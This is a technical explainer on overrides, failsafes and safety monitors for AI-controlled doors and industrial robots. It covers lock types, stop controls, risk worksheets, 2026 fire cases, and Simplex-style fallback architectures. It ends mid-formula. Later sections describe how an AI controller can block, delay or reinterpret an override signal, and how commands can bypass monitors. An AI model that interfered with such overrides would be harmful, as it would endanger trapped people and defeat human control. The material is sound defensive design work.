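# Manual overrides and failsafes for AI-controlled doors, locks and industrial robots

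## What overrides and failsafes are, and how they differ

A failsafe puts a door or machine into a safe state without anyone acting. A manual override lets a person set its state regardless of commands from its automatic controls. Exit doors and factory machines had both long before they had much software. When a learned model or a language model issues the commands, designers have to plan for a different kind of failure, because the software can be wrong even when the power and hardware are working.

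Suppose an office door has an electric lock, and building software with a learned model uses camera images, badge records and the calendar to decide when the door should lock. In a factory, a learned planner uses camera images to work out each movement of a robot arm behind a fence. A command takes much the same route through both systems. It starts at a sensor and passes to the AI controller, the learned or language-model software that decides what the door or robot should do. It then goes to an ordinary controller with a fixed program, and ends at an actuator, the part that physically holds or moves something.

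### From sensor to actuator

Stanford University's 2012 guide, *Access Control Enterprise System (ACES)*, divides a card-controlled door system into three parts. The door has a card reader, an electrified release that unlocks it, and a request-to-exit device that lets people leave without setting off an alarm. A nearby panel, the access controller, uses the reader's input to decide whether to admit the cardholder and sends the unlocking signal. A central server stores the list of cardholders and the rules, such as no entry by side doors after 6 p.m. According to SDM's *Building the Architecture*, the decision may be made in the reader, the panel or a central computer, and a relay, an electrically operated switch, then typically opens the door. In the office example, the AI controller replaces the server's fixed rules with a model's judgement but leaves the panel, relay and lock unchanged.

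The robot's ordinary controller is the robot control that the manufacturer supplies. In ISO's *Robotics*, the 2025 safety standard for industrial robots, "robot" covers the arm with its actuators, the robot control, and the means of programming it, including any communications interface. A learned planner would normally send target positions through that interface, and the robot control would turn them into motor movement.

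A person can break in at every point along the way:

| Point in the chain | At the office door | At the robot | What must still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Present a card or press a request-to-exit button | Open the fence gate or step in front of a scanner | The sensor and whatever acts on its signal |
| AI controller | Cancel the lock command at a console | Cancel the task on the planner's screen | The AI software and everything below it |
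| Ordinary controller | Order the panel to unlock | Press stop on the control panel or hand-held pendant | The controller and its output |
| Power to the actuator | Press a button that cuts the lock's current | Press the emergency stop | The stop or release circuit |
| Actuator | Turn the inside lever, or a key from outside | Move the arm by hand with its drives off, where the maker provides for that | The mechanical parts |

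In general, the closer to the actuator a person acts, the fewer components have to be working. An exit button that interrupts the lock's power supply is an override, while one wired only to the panel sends a request to software. Both can be mounted in the same place on the wall, so an inspector has to trace the wire or read the circuit diagram to tell which one is there.

### Why a system usually needs both

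A failsafe responds automatically to a physical event, such as a power loss, an opened gate or a broken component, whereas a manual override works only when a person notices a problem and acts. One example of a failsafe is in the European Union's Machinery Regulation, which covers movable guards with an interlock, a switch that stops the machine when the guard opens. If part of such a guard is missing or fails, the dangerous movement must stop or be unable to start.

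A failsafe handles only the events its designer foresaw and gave it a way to detect, and these often do not include a bad decision by the AI controller. Suppose the building software mistakes a lunchtime crowd for an intrusion and locks the office door. The failsafe does not trigger, because the lock has power, the panel has received a valid command, and nothing in the circuit has failed. But a person standing at the door can see the mistake immediately.

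An override does not help when no one is there to use it, or when the person it should protect is pinned, unconscious or too slow to react. A robot arm can strike someone before an onlooker reaches the button. These systems therefore usually pair a safeguard that acts automatically with a control that a person can reach.

Overrides and failsafes often share hardware. A release button beside a magnetic lock cuts the lock's power, so pressing it triggers the same failsafe that opens the lock in a power failure. This is economical, but the override and the failsafe need separate tests. If the button works through a relay whose contacts have stuck closed, pressing it will do nothing, even though the lock will still open when an inspector switches off the mains.

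### Fail-safe and fail-secure locks

In the lock trade, "fail-safe" has a narrower meaning than in ordinary engineering. A fail-safe lock unlocks when it loses power, while a fail-secure lock stays locked against entry. According to iDigHardware, a reference site on door hardware and building codes, both terms typically describe only the outside of the door, where people need a key or a card.

The electromagnetic lock is the simplest fail-safe design. While current flows, an electromagnet on the door frame holds a steel plate, the armature, that is attached to the door. When the current stops, the magnet releases the plate, so electromagnetic locks come only in fail-safe versions.

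A strike is the part of the door frame that catches the latchbolt. An electric strike has a spring-loaded piece, the keeper, that can either hold the latchbolt or let it pass. While the keeper holds, nobody can pull the door open from outside without a key. When the system admits someone, the keeper moves freely and the latchbolt pulls through it. Electric strikes come in fail-safe and fail-secure versions. In a fail-secure strike, power frees the keeper, so a power cut leaves the door latched.

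On most doors, people can still get out during a power cut, because the inside lever pulls the latchbolt back into the door and leaves the keeper with nothing to hold. The lever works the same way with or without power, whatever the software has commanded. This is called free egress, which means that a person can leave with one ordinary movement of the door hardware, without a key, code, power or permission.

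Double-cylinder institutional locks are an exception because they need a key on the inside too. iDigHardware warns against them on any door that people need for escape unless the code specifically allows it. A classroom security lock also has two cylinders but lets people leave freely, so an inspector can't tell the two apart by counting keyholes and has to try the inside lever with the outside locked.

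A fail-safe magnetic lock, despite its name, needs more care on an exit because it has no latchbolt for a lever to withdraw. "Fail-safe" on its data sheet refers only to loss of power. The magnet holds as long as current flows, and current keeps flowing if the AI controller freezes, the network connection drops, or the model is mistaken. Building codes therefore require separate release devices on these locks.

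Greene (2018) points out in *Fail safe vs. fail secure* that the choice between the two versions depends more on security than on life safety, because most electrified locks let people out either way. A fail-safe lock lets in anyone outside when the power fails, and it draws current the whole time it is locked. It is typically used on stairwell doors, because people who have entered the stairs during a fire may need to get back onto a floor and find another way out. Electric strikes on fire doors, however, must be fail-secure so that the door stays latched against the fire.

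### Four controls that all seem to mean "stop"

A robot has no inside lever, and the person beside it may have several ways to halt it. They are not interchangeable.

The **emergency stop** is meant to avert harm. *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) requires that a single human action start it. It must be available at all times and override every other function in every operating mode, without impairing other protective functions such as the release of a trapped person. The stop holds until someone resets it by hand, and the reset must not start the machine. The standard also requires a design that lets people decide whether to press the button without having to consider the consequences. Operators who know that the button makes the gripper drop a heavy casting will hesitate to press it, and that hesitation is a design fault.

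An **ordinary stop**, or normal stop, is for the end of a shift or a change of task. The Machinery Regulation gives it priority over the start controls and requires power to the actuators to be cut once the machine has stopped. The 2025 robot standards treat it as a separate safety function. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that the robot should stop without releasing its load, and that the change is partly meant to discourage people from using the emergency stop as an off button.

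A **pause** leaves the power on. The Machinery Regulation calls this an operational stop and allows it only if the control system monitors and maintains the standstill. A pause button on the planner's screen may offer much less protection. Unless something outside the planner monitors the standstill, the button only sends a message to the AI controller, which will not act on it if it has frozen.

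The **power switch**, called an isolator in machine safety, separates the machine from all its energy sources so that people can work on it. A technician must be able to lock it off wherever reconnection could endanger someone, and there must be a safe way to release any energy left in the circuits. It is a poor emergency control because stopping safely can require some equipment to keep running, such as ISO's examples of brakes and magnetic chucks, which grip a workpiece by magnetism. Using an emergency stop as an isolator is also dangerous. ISO notes that an emergency stop does not count as a measure against unexpected start-up, so a technician who presses it and then goes through the gate has not isolated the robot.

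All four need a person to operate them, but a safeguard starts the protective stop automatically, for instance when a scanner detects someone. The protective stop is the failsafe counterpart to the emergency stop.

### Safety functions and how engineers grade them

A safety function is a function whose failure can immediately increase the risk of injury. Examples are stopping the arm when the gate opens and unlocking an exit in a fire. Finding the quickest route to the next part is not a safety function. According to DGUV's *Fourth Edition of EN ISO 13849-1*, from Germany's statutory accident insurers, a designer specifies a safety function by stating, among other things, the event that triggers it and the required reaction and reliability. The reaction has to reach the safe state, the condition in which people are least at risk. For the office door in a fire, this means being unlocked, and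 for the robot it usually means standing still with its load held.

The safety controller is the separate, simpler hardware and software that carries out safety functions and takes priority over the AI controller. The standards use a broader term, "safety-related parts of a control system", and ISO's *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13849-1, 2023) allows those parts to be separate from the machine's main control or built into it. ANSI's *ISO 13849-1:2023* gives an example in which they start where the safety signal begins, at the cam and roller of a position switch, and end at the main contacts of the contactor, a heavy relay that switches power. For the robot's gate, that path would run from the gate switch through the safety controller to the motor supply, and the learned planner would not be part of it.

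The performance level, or PL, grades how reliably those parts perform a given safety function, from a (lowest) to e (highest). The higher the risk, the higher the level the function needs. Each PL applies to a single function, so a robot as a whole does not have one, and a good record does not give a planner a PL. For robot installations, IBF Solutions gives the default levels as c for the emergency stop and d for the protective stop, though a designer may depart from these after a fuller risk assessment. The lower default for the emergency stop is consistent with how both ISO and the European Union treat it, as a backup to other safeguards and never a substitute for them.

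### Who writes the rules

The main American documents on doors are the International Code Council's International Building Code and two from the National Fire Protection Association, NFPA 101 (the Life Safety Code) and NFPA 80 (on fire doors). These are model codes, which bind a building only where a state or city has adopted them. States and cities often adopt an older edition and make local changes, so an inspector starts by finding out which edition is in force.

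The standards for machines come from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and the IEC, its electrical counterpart. ISO 12100 covers general risk assessment. ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061 cover safety-related control systems, ISO 13850 covers the emergency stop, ISO 14119 covers interlocks on guards, and IEC 60204-1 covers electrical equipment. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, with one part for the robot and another for the finished installation. If a standard for a specific kind of machine differs from a general one, the specific standard takes precedence. North American bodies adopted earlier editions of ISO 10218 as ANSI R15.06 and CSA Z434, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*.

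ISO 13849-1 extends to automatic doors and gates, so a motorised office door can come under machine standards for its movement and building codes for its use as an exit. ISO 10218 applies only to workplaces that exclude the public, so it does not cover an industrial robot arm serving drinks in a hotel lobby.

ISO and IEC standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. In the European Union, a manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one listed in the EU's Official Journal, is legally presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. The EU listed the 2025 robot standards under the Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026. The Machinery Regulation replaces that directive on 20 January 2027.

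The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) determines which rules apply to AI that performs a safety function in a machine. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the technical requirements now fall mainly under the Machinery Regulation instead of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to the machinery rules.

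## Finding who can be trapped or struck, and choosing the safe state

Before choosing a lock or a stop button, a designer has to find out who could be hurt, by which door or machine, and in what circumstances. A worksheet is enough for this, with a row for each door, lock and machine and a column for each event that might put someone in danger. Each cell records what the device would do and who would be worse off, and the last column gives the safe state. The risk-assessment standard ISO 12100 sets out a similar process for machine builders, who define the limits of the machine's use, identify its hazards and then estimate the size of the risk. Building codes set fixed rules for exits, but a designer who has followed them still has to find out what a particular AI controller can do to a particular door.

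### The procedure

1. List every powered door, lock and moving machine, and every unpowered lock on the same escape routes.
2. List everyone who may be near each of them, at any hour.
3. For each device, ask what happens on loss of power, loss of the network, a crash of the AI controller, a wrong command from it, a fire alarm and a security alarm.
4. Choose the state in which those people are least at risk, and check that the device reaches it in all six events.
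5. Where no single state is safe for everyone, settle the conflict on paper and record who approved the answer.

The designer should make the first list by walking each escape route from the farthest room to the street. The AI controller's device list contains only what the software can command, so it omits the padlock on the roof door and the shutter with its own key switch. Either can turn an escape route into a dead end. For each door, the designer notes what holds it shut, where that part gets its power and which controllers can command it. At the robot, the list includes the arm, the conveyor, the turntable and the powered gate, along with anything that can still move with the power off, such as a raised load, a compressed spring or a pressurized air cylinder.

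It is easier to list the people who use a door every day than to remember the cleaner who arrives at ten at night, the technician working inside the robot's fence, the contractor above the ceiling and the visitor without a badge. Some people cannot hear an alarm or read the sign on a release button. Others cannot push a heavy door because they use a wheelchair, are carrying a child or have little strength, so unlocking it is not enough to let them out. If a motor normally opens the door and the power fails, they need either a door light enough to push or someone to open it.

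With an AI controller, this step also involves finding people who are missing from its data. If one person badges into an office and holds the door for another, the records will show an empty room when the first badges out, even if the second is still inside. A model that has learned when the office is usually empty will likewise miss a cleaner on a new shift. An estimate of who is inside is therefore a poor basis for locking an exit, even if it is accurate on average.

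### Six events to ask about

The office door and the fenced robot arm show what the third step turns up. The door in this example has a magnetic lock.

| Event | At the office door | At the robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of power | The magnet releases, unless a backup battery feeds it | Brakes should hold the arm, but the gripper may let go |
| Loss of the network | The panel typically carries on with its last instruction, which may have been "lock" | The arm may stop in mid-path or finish its last movement |
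| Crash of the AI controller | The panel may not notice if the connection stays open | The robot control runs out of target positions, perhaps with a part half inserted |
| Wrong AI command | Healthy equipment locks a room full of people | The arm moves at a permitted speed to the wrong place |
| Fire alarm | The alarm may cut the lock's current by its own wire, or only send software a message | The arm may halt across the technician's way out |
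| Security alarm | The lock may hold against people leaving as well as intruders | The gate may lock with someone inside the fence |

"Loss of power" covers several different events. If the mains fail but the backup battery works, the magnet keeps holding the door locked, as the battery is meant to ensure. A blown fuse may cut power to the card reader while the lock, on another circuit, stays energised. The designer has to trace each supply separately and then work out what happens when power returns, because a lock that re-engages during an evacuation, or a robot that resumes its task, can hurt someone who was safe until then.

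Events can also happen together, as when a fire cuts power and the network within minutes of setting off the alarm. Six events make 15 possible pairs, so a building with 40 separate devices has 240 cells for single events and 600 for pairs. Nobody will check them all carefully. Identical doors can share a row, and the designer can start with pairs that have a common cause, such as fire and partial loss of power. The Lucknow and Delhi fires show why that pair deserves attention, although the evidence about the locks themselves is weak.

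### What is known about the Lucknow fire

Two fires in India killed 38 people in June 2026, and witnesses or reporters blamed electronic doors in both buildings. The second fire, on 22 June in Aliganj, Lucknow, killed 15 people. An animation company and its training centre occupied the upper floors, above a pet shop. Free Press Journal's *One Staircase, Failed Biometric Gate* reported from preliminary investigations that a single staircase served as entrance and exit and that a thumbprint reader controlled the main entrance. About 30 people were inside, and the roof door was locked. Eight to ten students climbed down cables and water pipes on the outside wall, and three or four jumped from the second floor.

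The claims about the gate come from a few people and do not quite agree. One student who escaped told the newspaper that the fingerprint system went dead and that those inside could not open the gate. A man named Yash, whose friend was among the victims, gave the newspaper much the same account, but Ghosh's *No way out* quoted him as saying that "the gate locked automatically and it took time to open it." These are different faults, because a dead reader leaves a door as it was, while a gate that locks itself has reacted to something, such as a loss of power in a fail-secure lock. Neither account places Yash inside the building, so he may have been repeating what others told him.

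Press accounts soon repeated these claims with more certainty. Free Press Journal's *Blueprint Of A Tragedy* states as fact that the fire disrupted the electrical supply and that the biometric system then jammed, locking the students in permanently. Neither witness said that much, and Yash's remark about the time it took implies that someone did get the gate open.

Ghosh reported that the authorities had not confirmed that the lock malfunctioned or affected the evacuation, but Lucknow's chief fire officer, Ankush Mittal, told him that smoke had choked the staircase. Because the building had no fire exit or second entry, Mittal's crews broke in through the wall of the house next door. Doctors who examined the dead found that smoke had killed all 15, according to ThePrint's *Smoke inhalation, not flames, killed all 15 in Lucknow fire* (2026). The Siasat Daily reported that the police complaint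 alleges the premises lacked adequate emergency exits and had no means of preventing smoke from building up.

A two-member special investigation team then took up the case. Hindustan Times' *Lucknow fire tragedy* reported that unnamed officials expected the team to recommend making fire clearance compulsory for buildings from 12 metres in height instead of 15. The officials also said that the building may have drawn nearly 40 kilowatts through a connection approved for about 20. The team's report reached the Supreme Court in a sealed cover on 22 September, the day of a hearing, according to Amar Ujala's *अलीगंज अग्निकांड* (2026), a Hindi newspaper report from that day. The seal keeps any finding about the gate from the public. The state had still not disclosed which officials and engineers the team held responsible, the newspaper reported, and the court set the next hearing for 23 November.

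On this evidence, the single smoke-filled staircase is a well-established cause of the deaths, and the gate is a plausible contributor. A gate that opened at once would have helped anyone who reached it in the first minutes, but people who arrived later would have faced stairs that even firefighters could not use.

### What is known about the Delhi fire

Nineteen days earlier, on 3 June, a fire had spread through Flourish Stay, a bed-and-breakfast in the Hauz Rani area of Delhi. Early reports put the death toll at 21, and ETV Bharat's *मालवीय नगर अग्निकांड मामला* (2026) still put it at 22 in November. The best-supported figure is 23, which appears in coverage of both the official inquiry and the criminal charges.

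The claim about an electronic door rests on press accounts. Two days after the fire, Singh (2026) wrote in *Malviya Nagar B&B had no fire NOC, one exit, unauthorised cylinders* that a sensor-operated door on the only stairway had failed, but he gave no source for this. (A fire NOC, or no-objection certificate, is the fire service's clearance for a building.) He also described sealed windows and a blocked roof exit. *Blueprint Of A Tragedy* reports that a power failure jammed the sensor-operated gate and the key-card doors, shutting more than 50 guests in their rooms. The claim about the rooms is doubtful because hotel card locks usually run on their own batteries and open freely from the inside, so a power cut alone should not trap a guest. This hotel may have had unusual locks, but the claim needs better evidence than a newspaper's assertion.

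Officials told The Indian Express (*South Delhi blaze*) that police and residents broke the locks at the entries to the basement and the roof to reach people inside. These may have been ordinary padlocks rather than electronic locks. ETV Bharat reports that the people who died were in the basement. If that is right, the lock on the basement entry may have mattered more than the door on the stairs.

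Press reports on the magistrate's 111-page inquiry describe failings in ventilation and licensing, as well as illegal construction. NDTV's *Licence Renewed Day Before Delhi Fire That Killed 23* reported that smoke blocked the main exit and that rescuers broke windows to bring guests out. The inquiry left the cause of the fire open until forensic, fire-service and electrical experts had reported. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Facts concealed deliberately’*, it concluded that poor ventilation in the rooms, which tourism officials had overlooked when they licensed the hotel, probably contributed to several deaths.

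Police have since charged the owner, the manager and a cook (Hindustan Times, *1,500-page charge sheet filed on Delhi fire that killed 23*, 2026). On 3 November the investigating officer told the court that he was still waiting for the forensic report and for data from the building's video recorder. If the recorder survived and had a camera on the stairs, its footage could show whether the door moved.

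### What carries over to a lock under AI control

The reports describe fingerprint readers, key cards and sensors, which are ordinary electronic access control. Nothing in them suggests that a learned model decided when to lock, so they are not evidence of how often an AI controller would make a fatal mistake.

Four workers died in a fire at a shoe factory in Mangolpuri, Delhi, at the end of October. In Hindustan Times' *Lapses surface in yet another fire tragedy in Delhi's Mangolpuri*, a survivor said he ran down to the ground floor and found the main door, the side doors and the door to the next building locked. He asked why the guard had locked up and left. The locks need not have been electronic. As in the alleged failure in Lucknow, people inside depended on someone or something else to let them out, and that help was not available during the fire.

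If the office door opens from inside only on the AI controller's command, a server crash can trap people just as an absent guard can. A camera may make this worse, because smoke blocks its view when people most need the door to open. Face recognition may also fail when someone covers their face with a wet cloth. If the failure in Lucknow happened as alleged, a mechanical lever on the inside would have let people through.

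The fires are also a reason to analyse the whole escape route instead of the lock alone. People can escape only if every door and stair on at least one route stays usable, so if there is only one route, a single failure can trap them. A second route helps only if the same event does not close both. At Lucknow both were closed, the stairs by smoke and the roof by a lock. An inspector who finds that the release button on the office door works has therefore checked only one part of the route. If that door leads to a lobby where the same AI controller operates a second lock, one wrong command can still trap everyone between the two doors.

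### Who gets hurt by robots

The same list of people is needed for machines, but with more attention to where a person's body can fit. *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System* describes a death in 1984 at an automated die-casting system, which makes metal parts by forcing molten metal into a mould. A hydraulic robot that carried finished parts from the casting machine to a trimmer pinned the operator between its rear end and a steel safety bar. He had worked in die-casting for 15 years and attended a week of robotics training three weeks before.

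That accident is a reason to add two entries to the worksheet. The first is the gap between the back of the robot and any fixed object behind it. People tend to watch the gripper, but the back also moves and can trap someone against the object. In this case the object was there for safety, so the designer has to check every gap that opens and closes as any part of the arm moves, including gaps created by the guards. The second entry is the experienced operator. His 15 years in the trade and recent training did not keep him out of the gap, so "trained staff only" is not a reason to leave a worksheet cell blank.

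*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 reported accidents in South Korea in which robots injured operators between 2009 and 2019, with 27 to 49 a year. Manufacturing accounted for 355 of them, or 96 per cent, and the service and construction sectors for the other 14. Manufacturing also uses 89 per cent of the industrial robots, which explains most of its large share of the accidents. The count covers only injuries to operators, so a designer cannot use it to estimate how often robots hurt cleaners or visitors. If a company's own records show few injuries to those groups, that may also be because the records cover only operators.

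A robot with a fixed program repeats the same path, so a safety engineer can walk around it and mark where the arm comes close enough to a post to trap someone. An AI controller with a learned planner may choose a new path for each part. The engineer then has to assume the arm will reach every position it physically can, unless hardware or a separate safety function limits it to a smaller space.

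### Choosing the safe state

Once the designer has listed the devices, people and events, they can choose a safe state for each row. A common shortcut is to cut the power and assume the result is safe. The last column of the table below shows what cutting the power does in each case.

| Case | Safe state | Reason | If the power simply goes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office exit | Always free to open from inside; may stay locked from outside | People may have very little time, and a break-in usually does less harm than a blocked exit | A magnetic lock lets people out, but also lets anyone in |
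| Pharmacy door | Locked against entry, free to open from inside | The drugs stay secure and the staff can leave | A fail-safe lock leaves the drugs open to the public |
| Cold store | Closed, but always free to open from inside, with light and a call alarm inside | Someone shut in alone may have nobody within earshot | The light goes out, the alarm may fail, and a door with an unheated seal may freeze shut |
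| Room with gas fire suppression | Before release, gas held back while people leave; afterwards, door closed but free to open from inside | Some of these gases can suffocate people at the strength that puts out a fire | Warning sounders and extraction fans may stop |
| Robot arm holding a load | Standing still, brakes on, load still gripped | A falling load can crush someone | A vacuum or magnetic gripper may drop the load |
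| Two-legged robot | Lowered to a stable position clear of people, then switched off | Balance needs continuous power | The robot falls, perhaps onto someone |

The pharmacy door and the office exit should both open freely from inside. They differ only in whether someone outside should be able to get in during a power cut, which depends on what the room contains. Many apparent disputes between security and safety come from asking whether "the door" should be locked instead of describing each side separately.

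People also often confuse whether a door is locked with whether it is open. The gas suppression room needs a door that is unlocked but shut, because gas escapes through an open doorway and the fire may start again. An AI controller with a single "release" command might unlock that door or swing it open and hold it there. The worksheet should use separate terms for whether a door is locked and whether it is open.

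Loss of power needs its own cell even where the lock is purely mechanical, as the cold store shows. Some freezer doors have a heater around the frame to stop moisture from freezing the seal to it. After a long power cut, the seal may freeze and hold the door shut even though the inside release works. An inspector who tests only the handle on a mild day will miss this.

The usual safe state for the robot arm is standing still, but that would not have been enough in the die-casting death. If the arm has pinned someone, brakes that hold it in place keep them pinned. The row therefore needs a second entry for a person already caught, in which the load stays gripped and a rescuer can move the joint pressing on them. Releasing every brake at once would be wrong because a raised arm can drop under its own weight.

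A two-legged robot has no brakes that can keep it upright, so it needs time and a working control system to reach a safe state. If the control system has failed, the remaining protection is to keep everyone farther away than the robot could reach when it falls.

### When two safe states conflict

Some rows have two conflicting safe states. During a fire, gas suppression works best if the door stays closed, but anyone inside needs to open it to get out. During an attack, people in an office may want the door locked to keep an intruder out, even though it should unlock when the fire alarm goes off. In a dementia ward, an unlocked exit lets patients escape a fire but also lets them wander onto the road outside.

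Most of these conflicts weaken when the designer sets separate safe states for each side of a door, as with the pharmacy, for different times, or for different parts of a machine. A gas system can sound a warning and give people time to leave before it releases the gas. A gripper can keep its hold while another joint becomes free to move. Anyone still in the room when the gas is released can leave through a door that opens freely and shuts itself. A little gas escapes during the few seconds the door is open, and the designer can provide more to make up for it.

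If a real conflict remains, a rough calculation shows which mistake to prefer. Let p be the probability, when some alarm or sensor raises a doubt, that people need to get out. Let L be the harm if the door stays locked and they do need to, and U the harm if it unlocks and they do not. Staying locked has an expected harm of pL, and unlocking has an expected harm of (1 − p)U. Unlocking is therefore the better choice whenever

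p > U / (U + L).

If trapping people in a fire is 100 times as bad as an opportunist theft, the threshold is 1/101, so the door should unlock even if the chance of a real need is only one per cent. An AI's judgement is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify keeping the door locked at those odds. If the danger outside is an armed attacker, U may be as large as L. The threshold then rises to one half, and the right choice depends heavily on a probability that nobody knows well.

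Choosing a separate state for each side of the door avoids this problem. If people can always leave from inside while the outside stays locked, letting them out helps an intruder little or not at all. U is then close to zero, and so is the threshold. The occupants can decide for themselves whether to leave, and a false security alarm harms them much less. The dementia ward is harder because leaving is itself the danger. A designer might vary the state over time there, keeping the doors locked in ordinary use, releasing them on a fire alarm or power failure, and making staff responsible for going to them. Whether that is lawful depends on the local code.

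The numbers in such a calculation are guesses, and someone who wants a particular answer can usually find guesses that produce it. The calculation is still useful because the designer must state how bad each mistake would be, and a safety manager or fire officer can then challenge the figure. The settled order of priority should go into the safety controller or the wiring. If the AI controller ranks the alarms as they come in, a wrong command from it, which is already one of the six events, can reverse the priority just when people depend on it.

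### An exit state for each robot operation

A single safe state per robot may be too coarse when the robot does many jobs. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that engineers should define approved exit states for autonomous robots, so that they do not create new hazards when their permission to act is withdrawn. The argument starts from the fact that physical actions are not "atomic", a computing term for operations that either happen completely or do not happen at all. A bank transfer that fails halfway can leave both accounts as they were, but a robot that stops halfway through pouring metal leaves some of it in the mould.

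Withdrawal of permission differs from a fault or a hazard. A supervisor may cancel a job because the order has changed or the planner has started the wrong batch. Nobody is in danger in these cases, and an abrupt stop could create a danger. Gill-Lakhowal also points out that an action can be safe but unauthorised. An arm that keeps packing the wrong medicine behind its fence will not trip any safeguard, because none is designed to detect that error.

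If the fenced arm described earlier loads castings into a press, it needs four different exits, depending on the stage of the operation. While its gripper is empty and over open floor, it can stop where it is. Once it carries a casting, it should stop and keep its grip, then perhaps lower the part onto a stand if the wait is long. When the casting is half inside the press, stopping would leave the arm between the jaws, so the approved exit may be to back out slowly along the path it took in, while an interlock keeps the press open. If the gripper has begun to let go, finishing the release may be safer than stopping with the part half held.

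Some of this may exist already. Gill-Lakhowal names PackML, a common set of operating states for packaging machines, and ISA-88, a standard for batch processes such as mixing chemicals, along with fail positions and safety functions. A fail position is where a part goes when it loses power or air. For example, a spring may push a valve shut. He advises verifying what these cover. A press may have a well-defined "hold" state that its designers wrote for the press alone, without considering that an arm might be between its jaws.

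The exit movement is difficult because the robot has to keep moving after someone has withdrawn its permission to move. The AI controller should not direct this movement, because doubt about the controller may be the reason permission was withdrawn. A fixed program in the robot control can direct it instead. The protective stop also has to take priority over the exit, so if a scanner detects a person while the arm is backing out of the press, the arm stops, even in an awkward position.

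Approved exits depend on a list of operations, which makes them even harder to use with learned planners. A planner that accepts instructions in ordinary language may put together a movement that nobody listed. Designers can make the robot refuse any operation without an approved exit, but this gives up much of what the planner was for. Or they can attach exits to physical conditions, such as an empty gripper, a held load or an arm inside another machine. This keeps the list short, but the robot then has to recognise the condition correctly. In simple cases, a grip sensor and a position switch can do that without the planner's help, but they would not detect that the load is a beaker of acid, which must stay level.

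Gill-Lakhowal proposes testing by withdrawing permission at random moments and comparing the robot's behaviour with the approved plan. Random tests are good at exposing cases the designer did not think of, but they take many trials to find brief ones. Suppose the loading cycle takes 20 seconds and the arm is between the jaws for half a second of it. Each random withdrawal has a 2.5 per cent chance of landing in that half-second, so the tester needs 119 trials for a 95 per cent chance of hitting it at least once. A tester who already knows about the jaws should test that half-second directly and use the random trials for the rest of the cycle.

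He also asks engineers to document how quickly a withdrawal reaches the actuator, who approved the exit, and what authority the robot had throughout the action. The delay can change the exit. If the message takes a second to arrive and the arm moves at half a metre a second, the arm will travel half a metre before the exit begins. An arm that was over open floor when the supervisor pressed "cancel" may be inside the press by then.

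## Keeping the override independent of the AI

An override has to work independently of the AI controller. People press a release button or an emergency stop because the automatic control has done something wrong or has stopped responding. If the button's signal passes through the AI controller, the fault that made someone press it can also stop it from working. Such an override may still pass every test carried out while the software is working properly.

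An AI controller can block an override signal that passes through it, as when a crashed server stops forwarding messages to the door panel. It can also delay the signal, since a language model that takes two seconds over each decision will act on a stop request two seconds late. If it reinterprets the signal, the failure is harder to notice. For example, a model that receives a button press as one more input, alongside the camera image and the calendar, may classify the press as accidental.

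An inspector can check for independence by listing everything the override needs, from the button to the actuator, and crossing out whatever the AI controller runs on, can change or can switch off. The override is independent if the remaining parts can still open the door or stop the arm. If the override and the controller share a part, it is often an ordinary component, such as a network switch or a 24-volt power supply.

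A second copy of the AI is not an independent override. If a lock model wrongly classifies an office as empty while a cleaner is still inside, a second copy trained on the same badge records will make the same mistake. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that replicated computers remain vulnerable to shared design faults, and that using different algorithms or sensors reduces this problem. *GURU* (2026), which proposes a system of AI agents for engineering work, cites similar experience from nuclear plants, where the main concern is software faults common to every identical copy.

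### Four layers between a decision and a movement

A designer can apply the rule by putting three further layers between the AI controller and the people it could harm.

| Layer | At the office door | At the robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| AI controller | Asks the panel to lock | Proposes a target position |
| Safety monitor | Rejects a lock command while the fire alarm is active | Rejects a target outside a fixed box or above a fixed speed |
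| Safety controller | Cuts the lock's current on a signal from the alarm or exit button | Cuts motor power on a signal from the gate switch or scanner |
| Mechanical or hard-wired path | Lever that withdraws a latch, or button whose contacts carry the lock's current | Emergency stop wired to the motor supply, with brakes that springs close when current stops |

The AI controller only makes requests and has no direct connection to the actuator. The safety monitor compares each request with limits a person has set, then passes, replaces or blocks it. The safety controller takes its signals straight from the switches and alarms, so it can unlock the door or stop the arm even if the monitor has passed the AI's request. The mechanical or hard-wired path still works when all the software has failed.

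The monitor and the safety controller catch different faults. The monitor checks commands, so it can reject a bad target before the arm moves, without interrupting production. But it won't detect a stuck lock relay or an arm that drifts because of a worn brake, since no command caused either. The safety controller can respond to these physical conditions if it has sensors for them.

No monitor can catch every wrong command. A command that wrongly locks the office at lunchtime looks like one that correctly locks it at midnight. To tell them apart, a monitor would need its own estimate of who was inside, which would make it nearly as complicated as the model it was checking. It is better to make the wrong command harmless by fitting an inside lever that opens the door whatever the panel has done.

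The monitor also doesn't protect against commands that bypass it. A supplier's remote-support connection may reach the door panel directly, and a technician may plug a laptop into the robot control. An inspector should ask for every route a command can take, including those that staff use only for maintenance.

### The Simplex pattern

Control engineers call one version of this arrangement the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* credits to a 2001 paper by Sha. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally used it to try out new and complex controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while a system was running.

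A high-performance controller does the ordinary work but is not guaranteed to be safe. A simpler fallback controller, which engineers can verify, can take over. A decision module monitors the state of the system and the actions that the high-performance controller proposes. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the module switches to the fallback if a proposed action may be unsafe, and can switch back once the system is safe and stable.

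Simplex suits learned controllers because it does not depend on verifying them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that complete verification of realistic learned systems is still out of reach. Simplex instead lets the controller act only while the conditions that make its actions safe hold.

The decision module has to switch early enough for the fallback to succeed. Suppose the robot arm must not cross a line near a walkway. It moves at speed v, the decision module and relay together take a time t to react, and the brakes then slow the arm at a steady rate a. The distance it needs is

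d = vt + v² / 2a.

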